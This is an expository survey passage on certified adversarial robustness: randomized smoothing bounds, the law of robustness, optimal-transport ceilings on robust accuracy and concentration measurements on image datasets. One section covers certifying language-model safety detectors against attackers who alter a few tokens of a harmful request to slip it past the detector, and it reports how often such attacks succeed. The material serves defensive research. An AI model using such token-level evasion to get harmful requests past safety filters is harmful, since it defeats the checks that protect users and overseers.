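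*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bounds the radius that can be certified at a fixed noise level. The noise is drawn independently for each pixel from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. For q above 2, the certifiable ℓq radius shrinks at least as fast as d^(1/q−1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞.

The bad case is a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by t shifts the sum by t·d, so t of order σ/√d is enough to change the vote. The bound also leaves little room to improve on Gaussian noise by choosing another distribution from this family. If the winning label has 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%, no such noise can certify more than about three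 times the ℓ∞ radius that Gaussian noise certifies.

### Certificates that use more than the vote

Both theorems require a guarantee that holds for every base classifier with the observed votes, and the classifier in use may be far more robust than the worst of them. For example, one classifier from the discussion of the cube checks only whether one pixel value exceeds 0.5. If that value is 0.9, no ℓ∞ change below 0.4 alters the answer. Given enough votes, smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.4, but converting it to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, which makes it 388 times too small for an ImageNet photograph. A certifier that uses only the votes can't avoid this loss, because a classifier that adds up all the pixels can produce the same share of votes.

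*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues) also uses the gradient of the vote share, which the certifier can estimate from the same noisy queries. In the one-pixel example, the gradient points along a single pixel and has the greatest possible length for that value of p. Only a flat cut across that pixel's axis has such a gradient, so the certificate becomes exact. The vote share under Gaussian noise is so smooth that its derivatives of all orders at one point determine it everywhere. A certifier with all of these derivatives could compute the exact safe region wherever the winning label has more than half of the votes, so the theorems of Blum and Kumar cannot extend to certificates of this kind.

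The derivatives are hard to estimate. A CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million distinct second derivatives alone. Mohapatra and colleagues use no derivatives beyond the gradient, which gives much larger certified radii for ℓ1 attacks and for ℓ2 attacks on a single colour channel, but only slightly larger ones for general ℓ2 attacks.

An assumption about the images can also cancel the effect of higher dimension. If a 32 × 32 picture is enlarged to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, the noise required for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rises from 0.46 to 3.2. But a base classifier that averages each block reduces the noise by a factor of 7, back to 0.46, so the enlarged picture is exactly as hard to certify as the original. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue, for ℓ2 attacks, that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Real photographs contain some detail that the small version lacks,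 so for them the effective increase in noise lies somewhere between none and the full factor of 7.

### Certified accuracy

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. They tested 500 photographs, so by Hoeffding's inequality each figure is uncertain by about 6 percentage points as an estimate for all such photographs. In 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues compared their own method with a diffusion-based one that certified about twice the 2019 percentages at radii 1 and 2. That is considerable progress, but a radius of 2 on ImageNet guarantees protection against an ℓ∞ change of only 1.3/255.

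For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures than earlier smoothing methods:

| ℓ1 radius | Best earlier method in the comparison | Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 78.4% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 76.1% |

The certificates in the two columns rest on different assumptions. The new method saves time by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the input. Its certificates therefore depend on how well the approximation matches the network under noise, while certificates from counting votes do not.

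Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and attacks usually do less damage than it allows. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they succeeded on 17% of certified photographs within 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% within twice the radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar check on a language model. Certified accuracy ranged from 59% to 82%, while 91% to 100% of correctly classified inputs withstood the attacks. But those attacks targeted a substitute model, so part of the gap may come from weak attacks.

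### Certificates for language models

Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word, so in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead randomise tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They certify a safety detector, which decides whether a request is harmful, against an attacker who may replace up to k tokens of a harmful request to get it past the detector.

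One version hides each token with probability β before the detector receives the request. If the attacker changed k tokens, the mask hides all of them with probability β^k, and the detector then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the share of "harmful" votes by at most 1 − β^k.

If β is 0.9, the original vote is unanimous and the threshold is one half, this certifies six changed tokens. To certify 20, β must be at least 0.966, which leaves the detector about one token in thirty of the request. As with images, the noise needed to defend against a stronger attacker also destroys the content.

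A second version replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues prove that it certifies at least as much as masking, though its advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change only a region at the end of the request, a detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41.

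An ordinary rewording changes more tokens than that. A better calculation from the same votes would not help, because the bound is the best possible when only the vote share is known. There is also a wide gap between the bound and what attacks achieve. Even with 20 added tokens, the attack that Chen and colleagues built failed on more than 60% of requests against the randomised defences. They doubt that the defences are that robust, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to ask for, and suspect that the randomness only makes the attack's search harder.

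### The law of robustness

Smoothing modifies a function after training. Another option is to train a function with a small Lipschitz constant L, then compute a certified radius for each input by dividing the winning class's lead by L. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model must be large to have a small Lipschitz constant and also memorise noisy labels.

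Suppose there are m training examples in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1 that are partly random, and a model with N adjustable parameters. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with a moderate slope is nearly constant on almost all of the data. A mixture of several such distributions also qualifies. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, then apart from logarithmic factors its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

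√(md/N).

About m parameters are enough to fit m labels, but fitting them with a function whose slope stays bounded as the input dimension d grows takes about m·d. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, these counts are about 50,000 and 154 million.

The proof is simplest when every label is a coin toss between −1 and +1 and the model has to match them all. The values of a function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, cluster around their mean, so the function can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. For at least one of these two values, the probability that the function is near it on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the m labels equal that value, so the function fits the sample with probability at most about exp(−md/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly e^N different functions, again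 ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(N − md/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least of order md/N.

This many parameters is also nearly enough. For m training points on a high-dimensional sphere, a model can store each point's d coordinates and its label, m(d + 1) numbers in total, and place a smooth bump at each point.

Bubeck and Sellke use the law to speculate that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters. This estimate relies on guessing that the effective dimension is roughly 100 times smaller than the number of pixel values. They had to make a similar adjustment for MNIST, where m·d is 47 million but networks with 200,000 to 3 million parameters were already fairly robust in experiments.

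The most important qualification for certificates is that L is the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data even when its average squared slope is exponentially small, so a certificate based on the slope near each input may do far better than the law implies. The law also does not limit a model that stops training before it memorises noise.

### Why the law needs isoperimetry

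Suppose all inputs come from a list of 50,000 known points in 3,072 dimensions, any two of them at least 1 apart. A model with one bump of adjustable height at each point has 50,000 parameters. Given a sample of 50,000 examples, it can match the average observed label at every point, which removes about 63% of the noise, and its slope stays moderate because the bumps do not overlap. A smooth function can be +1 on half of the list and −1 on the other half, so isoperimetry fails for these data and the factor of d disappears.

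Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and obtain a lower bound of order √(m/N) on the Lipschitz constant. They conclude that about m parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. The bound adds little, however, because fitting the noise takes about m parameters in any case, so √(m/N) hardly rises above 1, and any function that takes both values −1 and +1 in that ball already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. A second bound, of order m^(1/d), holds for models of any size, because enough points in a ball must lie close together and some close pairs will have different labels. In 3,072 dimensions, however, m^(1/d) reaches 2 only with about 2^3,072 examples.

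Some assumption about the data is therefore necessary, but it can be weaker than isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. These include Gaussian distributions and some with heavier tails, such as independent Laplace noise, which violates isoperimetry.

The original bound holds while N is at most about 61m, up to logarithmic factors. For larger models, Peter proves a bound of order m√d/N, which in very high dimension requires only about m√d parameters for a moderate slope, rather than m·d. Peter also constructs log-concave data for which the bound does weaken, but the construction requires N to be more than 2²⁸ times m.

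With Peter's constants, the law is far from giving a usable number. For CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) with one parameter per example, the theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.1, on data whose scale is about 1. The law describes how the requirement grows but doesn't prove anything about a particular CIFAR-10 network.

Classifiers need a different version, because their labels change abruptly and have no Lipschitz constant. The scores behind the labels do have one, but multiplying all scores by ten changes it without moving the decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is also the largest average radius that per-input certificates could guarantee. Under isoperimetry and some mild conditions, a classifier that memorises label noise has an average distance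 of at most order √(N/(md)) in high dimension. This bound is of order 1/√d when N = m, and a distance that does not shrink with dimension again requires about m·d parameters.

In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, as estimated with attacks. On Gaussian data with a large variance, for which isoperimetry holds only with a poor constant, the distance fell again for the widest networks. Size alone is also not enough. Peter cites a result that some models built on random features stay fragile however many parameters they have.

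### Certificates and security

A mathematically sound certificate can still mislead the people who rely on it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet provide security. Academic tests certify clean examples with known labels, but the people running a deployed system don't know an input's true label or whether an attacker has already altered it. An altered image that the model misclassifies can also receive a certificate.

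This objection has less force against an attacker with a known budget. If an attack changed the prediction by moving an image a distance t, a valid certificate for the altered image has a radius of at most t, because the original lies at that distance and has a different prediction. So if the certified radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the attack did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but object that the prediction may still be wrong and that real attackers need not respect the budget or the norm.

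Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers. A published radius shows an attacker where not to search and which inputs probably need the smallest changes. They recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

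## The best robust accuracy that overlapping classes allow

Smoothing reaches certified accuracies well below 100%, and part of the shortfall may come from the data. If two photographs with different labels are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same image, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong under attack. Counting these conflicts gives an upper limit on robust accuracy that holds for every architecture and training method.

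### Matching points across classes

An attacker with budget r can turn two inputs into the same altered input exactly when they are at most 2r apart, because each can then move to the midpoint. Suppose a dataset has ten points in each of two classes, and we can form three pairs that share no points, each with one point from each class at most 2r apart. Under attack, every classifier misclassifies at least one point in each pair, because it gives their shared altered input only one label. At least 3 of the 20 points therefore fail, so robust accuracy is at most 85%.

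The pairs must not share points, because one point can cause many conflicts. If one cat lies within 2r of five dogs, a classifier can resolve all five conflicts by failing to be robustly correct on the cat. The relevant count is therefore the size of the largest matching, which is the largest set of conflicting pairs with no point in common.

This bound is exact. By the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem on graphs, if the largest matching has three pairs, then some set of three points includes at least one point from every conflict. A classifier can ignore those three points. No conflicts remain among the other 17, so it can assign each point's correct label to its entire perturbation set, which gives a robust accuracy of 85%.

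For distributions, we match probability mass instead of points. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and let M be the largest fraction of one class's mass that we can match with mass of the other class at distances of at most 2r. Then

least robust risk = M/2.

In the example, M is 30% and the least robust risk is 15%. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved this formula for constant-in-the-ball robustness in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019). Optimal transport finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the lowest total penalty, given a penalty for moving mass between any two points. Here the penalty is 0 for moves of up to 2r and 1 per unit of mass for longer moves, so the lowest total penalty is 1 − M.

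Dohmatob's theorem also uses transport, but it applies only when each class satisfies a particular inequality and the classifier makes some errors without an attack. The matching formula holds for any two distributions and any radius, and it limits the robust accuracy even of a classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but using it requires knowing the distributions.

### Gaussian classes

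For some distributions, the formula can be worked out by hand. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have standard deviation σ in every direction and means 2a apart. For ℓ2 attacks with r up to a, Pydi and Jog show that the least robust risk is

Φ((r − a)/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations. The matching that proves this shifts each class towards the other by r and pairs the mass where the shifted classes overlap. With a = 2 and σ = 1, the least risk is 2.3% without an attacker, 16% at r = 1 and 50% at r = 2.

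A flat boundary halfway between the means is the best classifier for attack budgets up to r = 2. For larger r, its robust risk exceeds 50%, so a constant classifier does better. A slight increase in the budget can therefore change the best classifier abruptly.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the best classifier can change even at small budgets. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the attacker can completely erase the difference between the classes in every coordinate where the means are at most 2r apart. As an example, take 401 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1. The class means are ±1.5 in the first coordinate and ±0.1 in each of the other 400. Two linear classifiers then have these risks:

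| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust risk at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 401 coordinates, weighted for the lowest ordinary error | 0.6% | 20% |
| Uses only the first coordinate | 6.7% | 8.1% |

The 400 weak coordinates are useful together, but an attacker with r = 0.1 can make them all useless. The second classifier has the lowest possible robust risk at this budget, so no classifier can exceed 91.9% robust accuracy. Reaching that accuracy means accepting an ordinary error about eleven times the lowest possible.

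Bhagoji and colleagues also apply the formula to a learner that must estimate the class means from examples. This gives the exact minimum robust risk in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues and closes the logarithmic gap between the earlier upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed.

### Ceilings measured on image datasets

To measure the best possible robust accuracy on real images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes. They calculated the distances between all 4 million pairs of images from different classes, marked the pairs at most 2r apart, and found the largest matching. They also trained networks adversarially at different ℓ2 radii and attacked them on the same data.

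| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy without an attack | ℓ2 radius beyond which training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits 3 and 7 | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dresses and sneakers | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cats and horses | 97% | 1.5 |

Even where training worked, the networks fell short of the ceiling. The gap grew with the radius, most noticeably on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, since a stronger attack might fool the networks more often. Poor generalisation to new images does not explain the gap, because the attacks were run on the same images used to calculate the ceiling.

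Overlap doesn't explain the failure on CIFAR-10 either. Pydi and Jog repeated the calculation for cats and dogs, with 5,000 images per class. The best possible robust accuracy was still 100% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, twice the radius at which training failed for cats and horses.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the ceiling on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 stayed at 100% up to a budget of 40/255 per pixel value, five times the common budget of 8/255. For cats and horses, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the ceiling fell below 100% only at budgets above 0.2, or 51/255. It was 100% at almost every budget they tried for their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classes. The ceiling has to fall to 50% at a budget of 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

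### Why a sample understates overlap

A ceiling of 100% on a few thousand images is weak evidence about the ceiling for the population they come from, because random points in high dimension are usually far apart even when their distributions overlap completely.

Suppose inputs are uniform on the unit sphere with d = 3,072, and a coin toss decides each label. No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, even without an attacker. But in a sample of 5,000 points per class, the closest two points with different labels are typically about 1.34 apart. The measured ceiling is therefore 100% for every r up to about 0.67, which is two thirds of an input's length. A larger sample would not help in practice, because revealing any overlap at r = 0.1 requires two points with different labels within 0.2 of each other, and fewer than one random pair in 10²⁰⁰⁰ is that close.

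The lowest robust risk that any classifier achieves on a random sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest achievable on the population, so sampling does not overstate the overlap on average. This is because the population's best classifier has a robust risk that, averaged over random samples, equals its true risk, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample.

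Overlap measured in a sample can therefore be used to bound the least risk on the population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the best classifier for the population is unlikely to do much worse on a random sample. Suppose the largest matching among 10,000 random examples has 1,000 pairs, so the least risk on the sample is 10%. Then, with 95% confidence, the least risk on the population is at least 8.8%, whatever the distribution.

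Finding no overlap in a sample does not prove that the ceiling on robust accuracy is high. As in Barber's argument about label probabilities, a sample of 10,000 examples is too small to distinguish coin-toss labels from labels permanently fixed for each of a trillion random points on the sphere. At r = 0.1, the ceiling is 50% with coin-toss labels and 100% with the fixed ones. Proving that a ceiling is high requires finding a robust classifier and measuring its robust accuracy on fresh examples.

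Pydi and Jog recognise that the true ceiling may be lower than the measured one. They also calculate ceilings for data with added Gaussian noise, which spreads out each image so that the classes overlap. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, the lowest possible error rate under attack rises from 0 to at least 25% when the noise level is half the mean distance between images of different classes. This is so much noise that, even without an attacker, the best classifier would confuse noisy copies of two images separated by the mean distance 16% of the time.

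They conclude that no algorithm can have a robust error below 25% at this radius, even if it trains on noisy images. This holds only if the test images are equally noisy. If a classifier trains on noisy images but is tested on clean ones, its robust accuracy is limited by the maximum for clean images, which may be higher.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, looking at pairs of points is not enough. Suppose three points, one from each class, form an equilateral triangle with side s, and the attacker can move each point by an ℓ2 distance of at most r. The attacker can move any two of the points to the same place if s is at most 2r, but can move all three to the same place only if s is at most about 1.73r.

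The difference matters for classifiers that may choose labels at random, when the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome. If s is between 1.73r and 2r, a classifier can toss a coin between two labels wherever two perturbation sets overlap, which makes it right about each point half of the time. If s is smaller, the attacker can move all three points to the same place. The probabilities of the three labels there add up to 1, so average accuracy is at most 1/3. In either case, a classifier that does not randomise can be right about only one of the three points. With two classes, randomising does not increase the best robust accuracy.

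*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) builds a "conflict hypergraph" that records every group of points that could all be altered into the same input. It then finds the highest possible robust accuracy by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Each constraint requires the probabilities of classifying the points in a group correctly to add up to at most 1.

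The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of classes, so *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) limits the calculation to groups of at most two or three points. Leaving out larger groups can only raise the calculated ceiling, so the ceiling still holds for every classifier. García Trillos and colleagues solve the smaller problem either by linear programming or by a faster approximate method that gives a slightly higher ceiling.

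They tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with all ten classes and 100 images per class. When the minimum robust risk was below 30%, including groups of three made almost no difference. With only four classes and 50 images per class, they could also include every group, and pairs alone gave nearly the same answer when the minimum risk was below 30%. These samples are much smaller than the two-class samples, so they are even more likely to miss overlap in the population.

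### The Bayes-error bound

The raw images show no overlap at small radii, so a lower ceiling requires an assumption about how the data is distributed between those images. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* makes such an assumption and obtains a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. According to the paper, the best certified accuracy at this budget rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

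The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can have without an attacker. It is above zero when some inputs, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog, have more than one plausible label. The paper cites a relabelling project in which human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they saw. It then extends the Bayes error to attacks in four steps.

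1. Estimate how densely each class fills every part of the input space.
2. Average each density over the perturbation set around every point, as if each input had moved at random.
3. Give each point the label of the class with the highest averaged density.
4. Count a point as lost if its perturbation set contains two different labels. Elsewhere, count only the share of examples that belong to other classes.

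For the image datasets, the first step uses kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each image and adds up the bumps. The result depends largely on their width. If the bumps are very narrow, the classes stay apart at 2/255 and the ceiling is 100%, as it is for the raw images. Wider bumps make the classes overlap. For example, with Gaussian bumps on two images of different classes, the best classifier mislabels 0.1% of samples when the centres are six standard deviations apart and 16% when they are two apart. The paper's main text does not give the width used, so readers cannot tell how much the 67.49% would change with another reasonable choice.

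Even with exact densities, the formula does not give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the third and fourth steps calculate the robust risk of one particular classifier, and another may do better. For the Gaussian classes with 401 coordinates, the formula gives about 80%, the robust accuracy of the classifier that uses all 401 coordinates. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate reaches 91.9%.

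The formula also perturbs each input twice, first at random and then by an attack. Suppose one class is at −1.1 on the number line, the other is at 1.1, and r = 1. A classifier that switches labels at 0 has zero robust risk. But the second step spreads the classes over the intervals from −2.1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 2.1. The fourth step counts the 40% of the mass within 0.9 of zero as errors, so the formula gives a ceiling of 60%, although the true ceiling is 100%. This second flaw probably matters less for images, because small random changes to thousands of pixel values largely cancel out.

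Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, repeat the formula and study a weaker requirement. It allows a small share κ of an input's perturbation set to receive a different label. They find that the highest possible accuracy under this requirement rises with κ, and that the best classifier gives each input the most common label in its perturbation set. The weaker requirement suits random disturbances, but an attacker can search for the perturbations that fail.

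A certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% on fresh CIFAR-10 images would disprove the ceiling. The Gaussian-mixture classifier of Emmanouilidis and colleagues reached 78.2% in 2026 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Changing every pixel value by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.43, so those certificates also cover an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They depend on CLEVER's estimates of Lipschitz constants, and they would still cover the budget if the true constants were up to 15% higher. CLEVER's errors on small networks have been larger than that, so the result is evidence against the ceiling but does not disprove it.

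## Measurements of how spread out and how separated image data are

The Bayes-error ceiling depends on an assumption about how images fill the space between the samples. Other researchers have tested the premise of the geometric theorems directly on image data, by measuring how quickly a set of images grows when it is expanded to include everything within an attacker's reach, and how far apart the classes are.

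### Searching for the error region that spreads least

If a classifier errs on 5% of images, its robust risk under the exact-in-the-ball definition is the probability of the r-neighbourhood of those errors. The least robust risk of any classifier with at least 5% ordinary error is therefore the smallest probability of the r-neighbourhood of any set with probability at least 5%. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, this least risk is above 99.9% at r = 0.1. Nobody can calculate it for photographs, because nobody knows their distribution.

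In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimate concentration from a sample of images. They search for a set that contains the required share of the sample and has as few of the other images as possible near it.

The search can't range over all possible sets. If 10,000 sample images are all more than r apart, the set could consist of any 500 of them. It would hold 5% of the sample and its neighbourhood would contain no other sample image, so the estimated risk would be 5%. Random points on the sphere would give the same estimate, although the true risk there is almost 100%. The estimate is wrong because the 500 points have no probability mass in the population.

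The remedy is to search only a simple family of sets, for which the fraction of a large sample that falls in each set is close to that set's true probability, for all the sets at once. The sets' neighbourhoods must also form a simple family, which isn't guaranteed, because a family with a small VC dimension can have neighbourhoods with a very large one. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tried sets defined by a neural network, but the results did not hold on new images.

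For ℓ∞ attacks, the candidate error regions consist of everything outside T boxes, and for ℓ2 attacks they are unions of T balls. The estimate provably converges to the true value as T grows, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images. The ℓ∞ algorithm draws boxes around the densest clusters of images and treats the rest of the space as the error region, because a neighbourhood that reached into a dense cluster would quickly take in many images.

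On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the best result used 40 boxes. The error region contained 5.9% of images not used in the search, and its neighbourhood contained 18.1%. The neighbourhood contained only 13.7% of the images used in the search, so even 40 boxes overfit noticeably.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared such regions with an adversarially trained network from 2018. The network had an ordinary error of 12.7% and a robust risk of 53%, while a region containing 14.2% of the images had a neighbourhood containing 29.2%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a trained network's robust risk was 10.7%, much closer to the 8.3% in the region's neighbourhood, and they concluded that this network was near the limit.

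### Half-spaces

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) overturned that conclusion by replacing the boxes with a single half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. The neighbourhood of a half-space is another half-space, which makes the search much easier. For example, the images whose average brightness exceeds some level form a half-space. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can change the average by at most 8/255, so the neighbourhood adds only images whose average is within 8/255 of the level.

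A good cut runs across a direction in which images vary a lot but an attacker can't move them far. For ℓ∞ attacks, the farthest an attacker can move an image along a direction is r times the sum of the absolute values of the weights that define it. Prescott and colleagues get their candidate directions by taking the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and raising their weights to various powers.

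They checked the method on 784 independent standard normal coordinates, where the answer is known. At r = 1, a set with half the mass has a neighbourhood of at least 84.13%. The method found one with 84.18%, while the boxes found no set whose neighbourhood left anything out. On CIFAR-10, with an error region of about 5%, the neighbourhoods held these shares of fresh images:

| ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-space (2021) |
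|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3, the estimated lower limit on robust risk fell from 7.2% to 1.75%, far below the network's robust risk of 10.7%.

Such an estimate can be too high because the family of sets searched doesn't contain the best one, because the search misses it, or because the sample is misleading. Fresh images make the last problem easy to control after the search. Prescott and colleagues evaluated each half-space on 30,000 of them, so by Hoeffding's inequality each measured share is accurate to about 0.8 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. Finding one good set is enough to prove that concentration is weak, but failing to find one would prove little, as the boxes showed.

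### Why a robust error region is not a robust classifier

The best CIFAR-10 network listed in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) had an ordinary error of about 8% and a robust risk of about 34% at 8/255. Concentration of measure can't explain this gap, because errors could in principle be arranged so that an attacker gains hardly anything from them.

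The classifier behind the 6.3% would be hard to build. It gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong label everywhere inside it, so constructing it requires the true rule. Anyone who had that rule could leave out the deliberate errors and have no exact-in-the-ball risk. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may not be learnable.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs, for any sample size, a family of distributions and proves that every learner's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%, even though each distribution allows 100%. The sign of a single coordinate gives the label, so one learner always finds a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy.

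The concentration estimate also doesn't depend on the labels, so it would still be 6.3% if someone relabelled all the images at random. Zhang and Evans illustrate the problem with two Gaussian classes. The error region that spreads least is a half-space at the far end of one class, where any sensible classifier is right, but real classifiers tend to err near the boundary between the classes.

They therefore restrict the search to sets of images that people find ambiguous. The relabelling project for CIFAR-10 gives the share of annotators who chose each label. An image's label uncertainty is 1, minus the share for its official label, plus the largest share for any other label. If 70% of annotators choose the official label, cat, and 20% choose dog, the uncertainty is 0.5. Label uncertainty averages below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust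 networks misclassified.

When Zhang and Evans required an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 and an error of at least 8%, the best robust accuracy they found at 8/255 was about 82%, compared with about 90% without the requirement. The 82% limit applies only to classifiers whose errors have at least that average uncertainty. A better search could also raise it, just as searching over half-spaces instead of boxes improved the earlier estimates.

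Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most failures under attack. Zhang and Evans let one network abstain on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the rest. It would have risen to 60.7% if the network had failed on every excluded image. The network therefore failed on most of these images, but they account for less than 2 percentage points of its roughly 40% robust error.

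### Distances between classes

The concentration estimates apply to constant-in-the-ball robustness only if the true label never changes within a perturbation set. Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. A robust classifier exists if that distance is always at least 2r.

| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to the training set | 2r for the usual attack radius |
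|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |

The CIFAR-10 classes in the sample would stay separated up to a perturbation budget of about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. SVHN has the least separation relative to its budget r, with a smallest distance between classes of 1.5 times 2r.

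The table leaves out a few bad examples. SVHN contains a duplicate image with conflicting labels and a very noisy image, and Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training examples. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, has three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. An exact duplicate with two labels makes perfect accuracy impossible, but a classifier has to get only one example in each such pair wrong.

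In high dimension, we would expect large distances between samples even if the classes overlapped completely, as with the coin-toss labels on the sphere. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that the underlying distributions are separated, but they argue that any close images with different labels are too rare to appear in the test set. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images came within 2r of a differently labelled training image, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new images would. But this bound covers only distances to the 50,000 training images. A new image could still be close to a photograph of another class that isn't in the training set.

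Separation also guarantees only that the other classes are far away, so an image may still be far from the training images of its own class. If a new photograph of a cat lies 0.30 from the nearest cat in the training set and 0.25 from the nearest dog, the nearest-neighbour rule will label it a dog even if the classes are perfectly separated. The robust classifier in the existence proof uses distances to the full classes, which cannot be determined from a finite sample.

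Yang and colleagues therefore blame training methods for the poor results in practice. The most robust networks were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

### The same images at several resolutions

All of these datasets except Restricted ImageNet consist of tiny images, whereas the geometric theorems concern what happens as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the resolution while keeping the content fixed, by shrinking large photographs of vegetable seeds and of food to several sizes. They did the same with a collection of artificial images, where the task is to identify which generator made each image.

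To test localisation, they enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal components and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d,

so that the volume is exp(−λd) and the typical side of the box has length exp(−λ). For the average class of vegetable seeds, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, which means that the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

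Because the box has so little volume, the class's density must reach at least exp(λd), which makes the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative about small changes. At λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds λ/π, or about 0.25. An attacker allowed changes that large could turn every image into the same uniform grey. Typical attacks in the study needed mean squared changes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

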